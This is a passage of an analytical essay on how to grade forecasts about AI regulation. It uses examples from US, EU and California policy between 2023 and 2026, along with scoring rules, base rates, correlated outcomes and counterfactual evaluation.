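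Washington changed direction again in 2026. The Week's *AI* attributes this partly to Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, and reports that the White House was considering a formal government review of new models before release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* notes that administration officials had mocked this idea when Biden's side proposed it. In June, Trump signed an order to strengthen the country's cyber defences, according to Axios' *AI oversight gap could leave a lasting legacy* (2026). By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had both obtained government approval for their latest models before releasing them widely. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) calls this "unthinkable just months ago" and says it came about through threats of export controls, licensing requirements and negotiations with agencies that sometimes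 disagreed.

Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an AI Security Institute, according to LawAI. The EU weakened some of its AI rules and strengthened others within a week. A law that took effect on 27 July postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. On 2 August, the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that make general-purpose AI models. Someone grading EU policy on 1 August would have seen the delay but not the new power.

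On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, as described in the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). The last grading date was three days later, on 7 October 2026, which is too soon to tell whether the new body will have any power.

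| Claim | End of 2023 | End of March 2025 | End of 2025 | 7 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett, read broadly: some major government has adopted broad, binding AI safety rules | Not yet | Right | Right | Right |
| Barnett, read as a claim about Washington: federal rules are stricter than when he wrote | Too early | Wrong | Wrong | Disputed |
| Yudkowsky: there is no international ban on large training runs | Right so far | Right so far | Right so far | Right so far |
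| "Inattentive humanity": governments largely ignore AI risk | Wrong | Right about Washington | Disputed | Wrong |

Yudkowsky has been right at every point so far, because nothing in these three years came close to a ban. This doesn't show much skill, since many people who disagreed with him about everything else would also have predicted no ban. Barnett's forecast, read broadly, became true when the EU adopted the AI Act and has stayed true. This was the easy part of his forecast, because the European Commission had proposed the act in 2021.

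Only the verdicts on Washington flip, mostly because one election changed who was in charge. If "by far the most likely scenario" means 80%, Barnett's forecast about Washington scores 0.64 in March 2025. In October 2026 it scores 0.04 if the government's informal approvals count as rules and 0.64 if they don't. Traders apparently expected little binding federal regulation in 2026. In May, they put the chance of a new federal requirement that year at 26% on Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which didn't count voluntary accords.

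The record from 2023 to 2025 is a problem for Barnett's claim about the trajectory, at least in the United States. AI became much more capable between the two administrations, but the federal government revoked its main AI safety order. The events of 2026 fit his view better, because a more dangerous model appeared and the same administration became more interested in checking models before release. Both periods are short, and Barnett can reasonably say that a trend over decades will have setbacks. But if he treats every setback as temporary, his forecast again has no deadline.

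### Adopted or still in force

A grader can keep some of these verdicts from changing by asking whether a government has ever adopted a rule instead of whether the rule is in force today. A later repeal doesn't change the answer to the first question. Barnett's dated claim uses the word "adopted", so a deception rule that took effect in 2030 and was repealed in 2031 would still make him right. This test doesn't work for his broader forecast, because he said that rules would become stricter over time.

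The difference grows with the deadline. Suppose again that Congress has a 15% chance each year of passing a law when none is in force, and that a later Congress has a 25% chance each year of repealing it. If a is the yearly chance of adoption and r the yearly chance of repeal, the chance that a law is in force after t years is

a/(a + r) × [1 − (1 − a − r)ᵗ]

| Deadline | Congress has passed a law at some point | A law is in force |
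|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 15% | 15% |
| 3 years | 39% | 29% |
| 10 years | 80% | 37% |

The chance in the last column never rises above 37.5%, however late the deadline. A prediction that Congress will pass a law is almost certain to come true if the deadline is late enough, but a prediction that a law will be in force on a given day may never have a better than even chance. When a forecaster writes only that there "will be regulation", the grader has to decide which of these she meant.

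Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* combines the two approaches. An act of Congress counts once it comes into force, even if it is later repealed. An executive order counts only if it stays in place through the opposing party's first 100 days in the White House. Biden's order would have failed this test because Trump revoked it within hours of his inauguration. The order might not have counted anyway, because the question requires safety evaluations or licensing that could in principle keep a model off the market.

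Treating orders more strictly than laws makes sense, because a new president can cancel an order with a signature. But the grader may have to wait years. An order that Trump signed in 2026 could not pass the test until 2029, or later if his party won the next election.

### Three ways to measure change

People often disagree about this record because they measure change against different baselines. Some compare today's policies with those on the day of the prediction, others with the high point of late 2023, and others with what the speaker thought necessary.

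| Measure | End of March 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Change since Yudkowsky's forecast in spring 2023 | More regulation, mainly in the EU | Much more regulation |
| Change since the end of 2023 | Less in Washington, more in the EU | More in the EU and some states, mixed in Washington |
| Distance from the worldwide moratorium that Yudkowsky wanted | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |

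In March 2025, three claims could all have been true: that governments had become more serious about AI since Yudkowsky's forecast, that Washington had abandoned the progress of 2023, and that the world was no closer to safety. For Barnett, measuring from the date of his forecast is almost the same as measuring from the progress of 2023, because he wrote during the Bletchley summit and within days of Biden's order. This made his forecast harder to meet. If he had written in March 2023, before the order existed, Washington in March 2025 would have looked about as unregulated as when he wrote, rather than less regulated.

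The distance from what the speaker thought necessary is the easiest measure to misuse, because people set very different standards. A commenter on Barnett's post found the events of 2023 slightly encouraging, but only because they made it a little more likely that governments would eventually halt AI development. He wrote that "little short of a Stop" would reduce his alarm much. Barnett saw the same events as clear signs that society would respond well. They agreed about what governments had done but not about how much was needed, mainly, they thought, because they held different views on how hard it is to make AI safe.

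MIRI had a standard between the two. It still wanted an indefinite moratorium enforced by an international agreement, but if governments weren't ready for that, they should build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project. By that standard there was some progress in 2026. A government that can delay a model's release has a small part of an off switch, although the approvals Axios describes concerned release, not training. The renamed US institute has testing agreements with most leading AI companies, but the Washington Examiner reports that these are voluntary, so they give the institute information but no power to stop a project.

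Barnett also expected rules roughly like those mainstream AI safety researchers would write if they were in charge, a standard his critics could use against him. Few of those researchers would have chosen a voluntary accord or postponed the EU's high-risk duties. But he gave no date for this expectation either, so as of October 2026 it is unfulfilled and not yet wrong.

A grader should report these measures separately and score only the one the speaker was predicting. Yudkowsky predicted that governments would not meet his standard, so distance from that standard is the right measure for him. The growth in regulation since 2023 is the right measure for someone who predicted only that there would be more regulation, but it is not evidence against Yudkowsky.

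### Credit for being early

A forecaster who does give a deadline can predict the right event but get the date wrong. In 2018, the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip makers would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. The authors graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. They defend the grade by arguing that a prediction only counts as a forecast if it can be wrong about timing.

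How early the forecast was depends on which event counts as fulfilling it. In May 2020, only about a year after the deadline, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that stopped TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker, from producing chips for the Chinese company Huawei. The much broader controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China came in October 2022, more than three years after the deadline.

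There is a good case for giving some credit to forecasts that come true after their deadlines. Someone who predicted in 2018 that the trade war would spread to chips understood the situation better than someone who thought it would stay limited to soybeans and steel. The forecast would also have been useful to anyone making long-term plans. A chip company choosing where to build a factory needs to know what will happen over ten years and would hardly care whether the trade war reached chips in 2019 or 2020. Tetlock's expert on Russia and Ukraine deserves similar credit, because a government that had taken him seriously could have spent twenty years preparing.

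The argument against crediting predictions that come true after their deadline is that an analyst could earn a perfect record by repeating the same warning until the event happens. Suppose she predicts every January that an event will happen that year, and its chance each year is 15%. The event will take about 6.7 years on average to happen, so she will make about 5.7 wrong forecasts for every right one. If graders credit the wrong ones for being early, her record rises from 15% correct to 100%, even though she knew nothing about the timing. Acting on her warnings would also have been expensive. A company that stockpiled chips every year would have paid to store them while they became obsolete.

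Crediting early calls also favours predictions of change. If an event happens in the sixth year, a forecaster who predicted it for the second year gets called prescient despite being four years off, while one who correctly predicted that it wouldn't happen in the first five years gets no credit.

A fairer method is to ask forecasters how likely an event is to happen by each of several dates, and to score each probability. In 2018, for example, one forecaster might have expected chips to enter the trade war soon, while another doubted it.

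| Deadline | Early forecaster | Doubter |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2019 | 60% | 5% |
| End of 2020 | 80% | 10% |
| End of 2022 | 90% | 20% |

On the first deadline alone, the doubter does far better, with a Brier score of 0.0025 against the early forecaster's 0.36. If the rule of May 2020 counts as the event, however, the early forecaster averages 0.14 over the three dates and the doubter 0.48. Averaging gives the early forecaster credit for being nearly right about the timing but still penalizes her for the year she got wrong, and repeating the forecast every year would not remove that penalty.

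If only the controls of October 2022 count, the order reverses and the early forecaster does worse, averaging 0.34 against the doubter's 0.22. With these dates and probabilities, the penalty for being three years early outweighs the credit for being right in the end. Adding a deadline in 2025 would help the early forecaster, so the grader should fix the dates before anyone knows the outcome. The State of AI Report gave only one date and no probability, so nobody can now say how much credit it deserves for being early.

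The same is true of Barnett's dated claim, though for a different reason. If he had also given probabilities for the end of 2025 and the end of 2028, readers could already have scored the first. Because 2035 is his only date, someone who expected the rule within two years could have made the same forecast as someone who expected it in the last month before the deadline.

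## Easy predictions, baselines and outcomes that move together

Even a prediction with a clear event, a date and a probability reveals little about the forecaster if almost anyone would have got it right. A raw hit rate gives as much credit for an easy prediction as for a hard one. Arb's difficulty ratings for the science fiction writers' predictions were one way to correct for this, but they depended on a grader's impression of how hard each prediction was. For some predictions, a scorer can instead use a base rate, which is how often events of that kind happen.

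### 221 bills and four laws

Members of the US Congress proposed 221 AI-related bills in 2024, and Congress passed four of them (1.8%), according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts only the federal bills that became law, so the 2025 edition is the latest with both numbers. Someone who knew nothing about the bills and predicted that none would pass would have been right for 98.2% of them.

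Most bills on any subject fail. Congress.wiki's *Legislation of the 119th Congress* (2026), an unofficial tracker, counted 14,757 bills in the first 16 months of the Congress that began in January 2025, of which the president had signed 83 (0.6%). AI bills have not done noticeably better since 2024. By February 2026, that Congress had passed one of the 145 AI bills introduced, according to Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill*. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, still listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act against non-consensual intimate images.

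These counts depend on what the counter includes. The 2025 edition of the AI Index reported 27 AI laws in the United States from 2016 to 2024, while the 2026 edition, using a new method, reported 25 from 2016 to 2025. State figures differ even more. VCU RISE, a university policy institute, found that state legislatures passed 142 AI bills between 2019 and 2024, but Stanford HAI counted 49 in 2023 and another 131 in 2024.

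A bill can also fail under its own number and become law inside a larger one. Congress often folds small bills into its annual defence act, and the AI Index counts that act only once. Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that fewer than 30 of the hundreds of AI bills introduced since 2017 had become law by May 2025, and that nearly half of those enacted were AI provisions inside defence or spending legislation. A prediction that a bill will not pass can therefore be right even though the bill's main provisions become law. The scorer should decide in advance whether that counts as a miss.

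Small changes in wording can turn a very safe prediction into a very bad one. If each of the 221 bills had an independent 1.8% chance of passing, the chance that all of them would fail was also about 1.8%, so "no AI bill will pass this year" was almost certain to be wrong. But none of the laws that the Congressional Research Service reviewed gave the government broad powers to regulate AI or banned any use of it. A pessimist who predicted every year that Congress would not regulate AI broadly would have been right every time up to that point, but would have been wrong in 2024 if the prediction had been that Congress would pass nothing on AI.

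### Measuring skill against a baseline

A Brier score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. The skill score compares a forecaster's Brier score with that of a baseline forecast on the same questions:

skill = 1 − BS(forecaster) / BS(baseline)

A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, one who only matches the baseline gets 0, and one who does worse than the baseline gets a negative score. For the 2024 bills, a natural baseline assigns every bill a probability of 1.8%, the base rate. Its Brier score is 0.018 × 0.982, or about 0.018.

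| Forecast | Hit rate | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% for every bill (the baseline) | 98.2% | 0.0178 | 0 |
| 0% for every bill | 98.2% | 0.0181 | −0.02 |
| 10% for every bill | 98.2% | 0.0245 | −0.38 |
| 30% for ten promising bills and 0.5% for the rest | 98.2% | 0.0140 | 0.21 |

The last row assumes that three of the ten promising bills passed, along with one of the other 211. All four forecasters have the same hit rate because none of them gave any bill more than a 50% chance of passing. Only the last forecaster knew something useful about which bills were more likely to pass. The forecaster who said 10% each time scored much worse than the baseline, even though her Brier score of 0.0245 looks very good compared with the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

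Skill scores on rare events are unstable. If only two of the ten promising bills and two of the rest had passed, the last forecaster's skill would have dropped from 0.21 to 0.06. If one of the ten and three of the rest had passed, it would have been −0.09. The test includes 221 predictions, but the result depends almost entirely on the four bills that passed.

The baseline also has to suit the question. A rate of 1.8% would be absurd for the RAISE Act in November 2025, because both chambers of New York's legislature had already passed it, and a bill that reaches an executive's desk will probably become law. Congress.wiki lists 83 signatures and 4 vetoes by the president, a signing rate of 95%. The 80% that prediction markets gave the RAISE Act has a skill of 0.96 against a baseline of 1.8%, but −15 against a baseline of 95%. Presidents may not be a good guide to governors, and a skill score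 from a single forecast means very little, but the example shows how much a scorer can change the score by choosing the baseline afterwards. Scorers should fix the baseline in advance, using only what people knew on the day of the forecast. The 1.8% in the table breaks this rule, because nobody knew it until the end of 2024.

### "Predict no change"

When no base rate is available, the simplest baseline is that things will stay as they are. Stanford HAI counted 25 AI-related regulations issued by federal agencies and the White House in 2023 and 59 in 2024. Its next count was 58 for 2025. A prediction of no change from the previous year would have been off by 34 in 2024 but by only one in 2025. Extending the previous year's growth would have given a prediction of 93 for 2025.

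Yet the 58 regulations of 2025 included President Trump's order telling agencies to suspend or rescind actions taken under President Biden's AI order if they conflicted with Trump's policy. A forecast of "no change" predicted the number of regulations very well but was badly wrong about what they would do. Scorers need a separate baseline to test predictions about the direction of policy.

In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Nuño Sempere warns that predicting no change "might do well, until it doesn't". He imagines a world with a 2% chance of a pandemic or similar catastrophe each year. A catastrophe takes 50 years on average to happen, and until one does, a forecaster who says 2% has a worse record than one who says roughly 0%.

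With Brier scores, the forecaster who says 2% loses 0.0004 in each quiet year and the one who says 0% loses nothing. After 49 quiet years the first has lost 0.0196. If the pandemic comes in the fiftieth year, she loses another 0.9604 and he loses 1, so her total loss is 0.98 and his is 1. She was right about the risk, but she trailed for 49 years and finished only 0.02 ahead. If the pandemic took more than 100 years to arrive, which has a 13% chance when the risk is 2% a year, she would still be behind after it happened.

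Her margin is so small partly because the Brier penalty for a mistake is never more than 1. Under the logarithmic score, another proper rule, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If the pandemic comes, someone who said 2% gets a penalty of 3.9, someone who said 0.1% gets 6.9, and someone who said 0% gets an infinite penalty. This rule suits warnings about rare disasters better, but a single careless 0% outweighs the rest of a forecaster's record if the event happens.

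Warnings about sudden policy shifts work the same way, though such shifts are more common than pandemics. Suppose that from January 2024 one analyst gave a 10% chance each quarter to a major reversal in federal AI policy, while another always predicted none. At the end of 2024 the second analyst had a perfect score of 0, and the first had 0.01. Trump revoked Biden's order a few weeks later, which moved the first analyst's average to 0.17 and the second's to 0.20. If the renewed federal interest in checking models in spring 2026 counts as another reversal, the averages by the end of September 2026 were 0.16 and 0.18. A scorer who stopped in December 2024 would have preferred the analyst who always predicted no reversal. The scorer would also have to define "major reversal" beforehand, because Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws could easily be counted as a third.

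### What a few quiet years can show

If an event does not happen in a given period, that is evidence against people who thought it probably would, but almost no evidence for or against people who thought it was unlikely, though possible.

| Yearly chance of the event | Chance of 3 quiet years | Chance of 10 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 94% | 82% |
| 10% | 73% | 35% |
| 30% | 34% | 3% |
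| 50% | 13% | 0.1% |

Three years without an event are eight times as likely if the yearly chance is 0% as if it is 50%, so they are strong evidence against a forecast of 50%. They are only 1.06 times as likely if the yearly chance is 0% as if it is 2%. Someone who initially thought 0% and 2% equally plausible would still give the 2% view a probability of about 48.5% after those three years. If the yearly chance were 2%, it would take 149 years for the probability of seeing no event to fall below 5%.

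A critic can therefore fairly say that someone who expected an AI catastrophe or a worldwide treaty within a year or two was too confident. But three uneventful years neither refute nor support a forecast that gave such an event a 2% chance each year. People who issue warnings without numbers fare worst, because a reader who remembers the warning as "probably" will count every quiet year against them.

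Collecting more predictions over the same three years may not help. If twenty different warnings would all have come true after one serious AI accident, and no such accident happened, the scorer has observed only that one event didn't occur.

### One election and twenty predictions

The US election of November 2024 decided many AI governance predictions at once. In mid-2024, someone optimistic about regulation might have predicted that developers would still have to report their largest training runs to the government a year later, that agencies would keep Biden's rules for their own use of AI, that the United States would sign the next summit's declaration, and that the planned limits on chip exports would take effect. All four would have failed within four months of Trump's inauguration. Biden's executive order on AI directed more than 50 agencies to take more than 100 specific actions,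 according to the Congressional Research Service, so a forecaster could have made over 100 predictions from that one document.

These predictions could have had different outcomes, because Trump's administration ordered a review of the actions taken under Biden's order, and some of those actions could have survived it. But anyone who knew the election result would have changed their probability for nearly all of the predictions in the same direction. Statisticians call such outcomes correlated, and measure the correlation between two outcomes with a number, ρ, that is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match.

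Correlation makes an average less reliable. If n outcomes each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For independent outcomes the second factor is 1. Dividing n by that factor therefore gives the number of independent predictions that would be equally informative, called the effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

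Twenty predictions with a correlation of 0.3 give 20/6.7, so they carry about as much information as three independent ones.

| Correlation | 20 predictions are worth | 100 predictions are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Going from 20 to 100 predictions adds little information when the correlation between their outcomes is 0.3, and no number of them would give as much information as more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent predictions. The scorer would learn more by adding one prediction about something unrelated than by adding those 80.

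A correlation of 0.3 isn't extreme. Suppose that an election was a toss-up, and that each of 20 federal safety measures had a 77% chance of surviving if one candidate won and a 23% chance if the other did. Each measure then had a 50% chance overall, and the correlation between any two was 0.27²/0.25, or about 0.29. Suppose also that optimists predicted that all 20 would survive, while pessimists with the same information predicted that none would. One camp would beat the other by at least 15 to 5 about 70% of the time, compared with 4% if the 20 outcomes were independent coin flips.

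A result of 15 to 5 mostly reflects which candidate won the election, but a scorer who forgot about the election would treat it as strong evidence that one camp understood governments better. If the pessimists had predicted the election result, they might deserve credit for that, but only as one success. Many of them were pessimistic for different reasons, such as the speed of AI progress or the weakness of international institutions.

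The problem is worst when each camp always takes the same side. If an analyst had been more hopeful than the crowd about ten of the measures and less hopeful about the other ten, the election would have helped her score on half of them and hurt it on the rest, and her total would better reflect her judgement of the individual measures. The comparison depends on the correlation between her advantages over the crowd on different measures, which can be low even if the outcomes move together.

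Nobody can estimate ρ reliably from a single election, so a scorer has to assume a value or show the result for several. Grouping the predictions by the event that decided them and counting each group once is often simpler. A scorecard can also include predictions about places and institutions that the election affected less. Stanford HAI reports that US states passed 150 AI laws in 2025, compared with 131 the year before, even though the new administration opposed much state regulation. Predictions about the EU also help, although American pressure on Brussels means they aren't fully independent either.

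### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A much larger test of whether short-term accuracy can separate optimists from pessimists comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people between June and October 2022. Some were experts on threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records on earlier forecasting questions. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the incentives rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that made other participants more accurate.

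By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

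Similar overall scores concealed large errors in opposite directions. Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters by more:

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
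| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology, and experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

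On these questions the experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The experts would probably have looked like the better forecasters if more of the 38 questions had been about AI, and the worse ones if more had been about climate. The four AI results are correlated, since faster general progress in language models would raise all of them. Together they are good evidence that superforecasters underestimated AI progress after 2022, but much weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

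Individual participants, whether experts or superforecasters, failed to beat two simple baselines, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Sempere expects "no change" to do well on such questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat "no change", but no evidence that it beat the trend.

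The tournament also asked participants how likely various catastrophes were by 2100, so the institute could check whether people's short-run accuracy was related to their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Someone who cites superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk therefore can't use these results to show that people with such estimates forecast better, and someone more worried can't use the AI benchmarks to show that worried people do.

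Accuracy and worry could still be related, because thirty-eight questions from a handful of fields measure a person's skill only roughly, and a noisy measure tends to hide any real relationship. If the questions had an average correlation of just 0.1, they would carry about as much information as eight independent ones. Who takes part is also a problem. Sempere noted that his own forecasting group, Samotsvety, expected more transformative change from AI than the tournament's superforecasters did, so even people with good short-term records disagree about it. He suspects that people learn from short-term forecasting to expect slow change, which may mislead them when they forecast decades ahead.

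The resolved questions covered weapons, energy and AI progress, so they test knowledge of technology much more than knowledge of governments. The next large batch resolves in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts a 9% chance. If he doesn't, their Brier scores will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, a negligible difference. If he does, the scores will be 0.98 and 0.83, and a single event will have given the experts a clear advantage.

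The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) has since launched a panel that could supply more frequent tests. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) started in November 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy, whom the institute surveys about once a month. Regular surveys will show how experts change their minds, and they record each forecast before the outcome is known. However, they won't necessarily provide many independent tests of governance forecasting. If 339 people answer twelve monthly questions about the same federal bill, all 4,068 forecasts will be tested against a single outcome.

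## Predictions that depend on what would have happened otherwise

Some predictions can't be scored even with a precise question and a good baseline, because the outcome that would settle them never happens. If a governor vetoes a bill, forecasts of its effects can't be tested. A claim that a law prevented accidents depends on what would have happened without the law, which nobody can observe. A warning can also lead people to prevent what it predicted, which makes the prediction look false.

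### Forecasts about a vetoed bill

State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. If an AI model cost over $100 million to train, the bill would have required its developer to test whether it could cause catastrophic harm. Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). They would have needed a way to switch off the models they controlled, and the attorney general could have held developers liable for harm (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

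Opponents expected the bill to drive companies away. Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024) made the firmest forecast, concluding that "substantial portions" of California's AI industries would close or leave the state, but gave no number or date. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, thought developers would probably build their products elsewhere. In a letter on the House Science Committee Democrats' site (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren saw a "real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California. A coalition letter from the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) described the bill as gradually phasing out open-source AI near the frontier.

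Supporters predicted the opposite. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, wrote that safety testing would not cause companies to locate elsewhere. *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* argues that the cost of testing would not deter any company rich enough to train a GPT-5-level model. Anthropic (2024), which the bill would have covered, was more cautious, writing that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" and that the burdens would probably be manageable if the state enforced it judiciously.

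Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, so a scorer should list all these forecasts as unscored. The AI industry stayed in California, but this does not refute Encina Advisors' forecast, which applied only if the bill became law. For the same reason, Wiener can't claim it as a success.

Even if Newsom had signed the bill, some of the predictions would have been hard to score. Encina Advisors and Andreessen Horowitz made theirs before the mid-August amendments, which removed a proposed regulator and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. If companies had stayed under the amended bill, both could have replied that they had predicted the effects of a harsher one. Anthropic's forecast also depended on judicious enforcement, and people would probably have disagreed about whether the state's enforcement was judicious.

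Part of the dispute was about how to read the bill. Wiener said it applied to any developer doing business in California, so moving to Texas would not help. Andreessen Horowitz found no such link to California in the text and thought developers could escape the bill by leaving. A court could have settled this without waiting to see whether any company moved.

A few forecasts in the same letters can still be checked despite the veto. Anthropic doubted that Congress would act in time, and whether Congress acted doesn't depend on California's decision. Andreessen Horowitz predicted that the number of models the bill covered would "likely at least triple within the year". A grader can still count models, but it is unclear which ones to include. The firm started from three models that exceeded 3 × 10²⁵ computing operations, the bill's threshold for fine-tuning an existing model. Wiener had written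 a month earlier that no publicly released model reached the main threshold of 10²⁶. A grader who accepts the firm's starting point needs to find at least nine models a year later, but if the starting point is Wiener's zero, any later count satisfies the prediction.

When a question's condition isn't met, forecasting sites usually annul the question, meaning they cancel it without a score. Manifold's *Assuming SB 1047 is passed, will the "compute threshold" of 10^26 flop* asked whether California would raise the threshold by 2030 and stood at 53%. Under its rules, the question is cancelled if the bill "is not passed". The legislature passed it, so a very literal reader could say the condition was met, but the rest of the rules make sense only for a bill that becomes law.

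### How far SB 53 tests the forecasts

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The new law omits much of what opponents had objected to in the earlier bill, so it is a poor basis for grading the old forecasts.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Required | Required, and published, for developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
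| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Ability to shut down models | Required | Not required |
| Penalties | 10% of a model's computing cost, then 30% for later violations (early August version) | Up to $1 million per violation |

The SB 53 column is based on National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), and the SB 1047 penalties are based on Andreessen Horowitz's description. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, a first violation could have cost $10 million under SB 1047, ten times the maximum under SB 53.

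Because SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047, companies staying under it is almost no evidence against the forecasts of an exodus under SB 1047, though an exodus under SB 53 would have been strong evidence for them. Suppose an opponent who expected SB 1047 to drive companies out gives SB 53 only a 10% chance of doing so, while a supporter gives it 1%. If companies stay, the opponent had expected this with 90% probability and the supporter with 99%, so the result favours the supporter by a factor of only 1.1. If companies leave, the result favours the opponent by a factor of ten.

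SB 53 requires a good deal of safety paperwork, so it is a better test of the claim that such paperwork wouldn't deter large developers. But it can't show how they would have reacted to liability or audits. In February 2026, Wiener thought it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). California has since moved closer to SB 1047, with two laws that set standards for independent AI audits and a registry of auditors, as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports. If a company leaves now, it will be harder to say which law was responsible.

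### What happened after a policy

Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, also argued against the forecasts of an exodus by recalling that people had made similar predictions about California's data privacy law, and that the state was still the centre of the technology industry. This refutes any prediction that the industry would collapse, but it doesn't show that the privacy law did no damage, because the industry might have grown faster without it.

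Andreessen Horowitz made the same mistake in the other direction. It blamed the loss of technology jobs in San Francisco and San Jose between 2022 and 2023 on California's reputation for burdensome rules. But large technology companies were laying off workers in many places at the time, so the cities might have lost jobs under any rules.

The usual remedy is to look at places that did not adopt the policy. Suppose AI employment in California grew by 10% in the year before a law and 12% in the year after, while growth in similar states without such a law went from 8% to 15%. California's growth rose by 2 percentage points and the other states' rose by 7, which suggests that the law reduced California's growth by 5 points, even though that growth went up. This works only if California would otherwise have followed the same trend as the other states. That is often doubtful, because governments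 tend to pass laws after something unusual has happened, such as an accident or a boom.

When no single place is similar enough, researchers can build a synthetic control, a weighted average of several places that resembles the one with the policy. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, used this method to study the tobacco control programme that California's voters approved in 1988. They combined five states, mainly Utah, Nevada, Montana and Colorado, into a synthetic California whose cigarette sales had closely matched the real state's before the programme. By 2000, annual sales in California were about 26 packs per person lower than in the synthetic state. The researchers then repeated the analysis for 38 other states, treating each as if it had adopted the programme. Relative to how closely each state had matched its synthetic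 version beforehand, California diverged the most. If the programme had no effect, the probability of California ranking first among the 39 states would be about 2.6%.

AI laws are harder to study this way, for three reasons. First, with only five comparable governments, the best possible result of such a test is first place out of six, which happens by chance 17% of the time. Second, California has no close match. Encina Advisors reported that Bay Area startups received 52.6% of the world's AI startup funding in 2023, so no other place could have received more than 47.4%, and a weighted average of other places can't exceed the largest of them. Researchers could compare growth rates instead, but they would have to assume that small AI industries grow like the largest one. Third, if a Californian law applies to every developer that does business there, as Wiener said of SB 1047, it also changes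 how companies behave in Texas, so researchers can't use Texas to estimate what would have happened without the law.

A threshold in the law can sometimes replace the missing comparison. Manifold's *If CA 1047 passes, will we see a cluster of open-source models* used one to test whether SB 1047 would amount to a ban on large open models. If developers released many open models just below the threshold and hardly any above it, the law would be the obvious explanation, because they would have little other reason to stop there. The question would resolve yes if there were four times as many open models just below the threshold as above it, and no if there were more above it. The rules don't cover ratios in between, but this test is still much better than arguing about what "effective ban" means. A similar test could use SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

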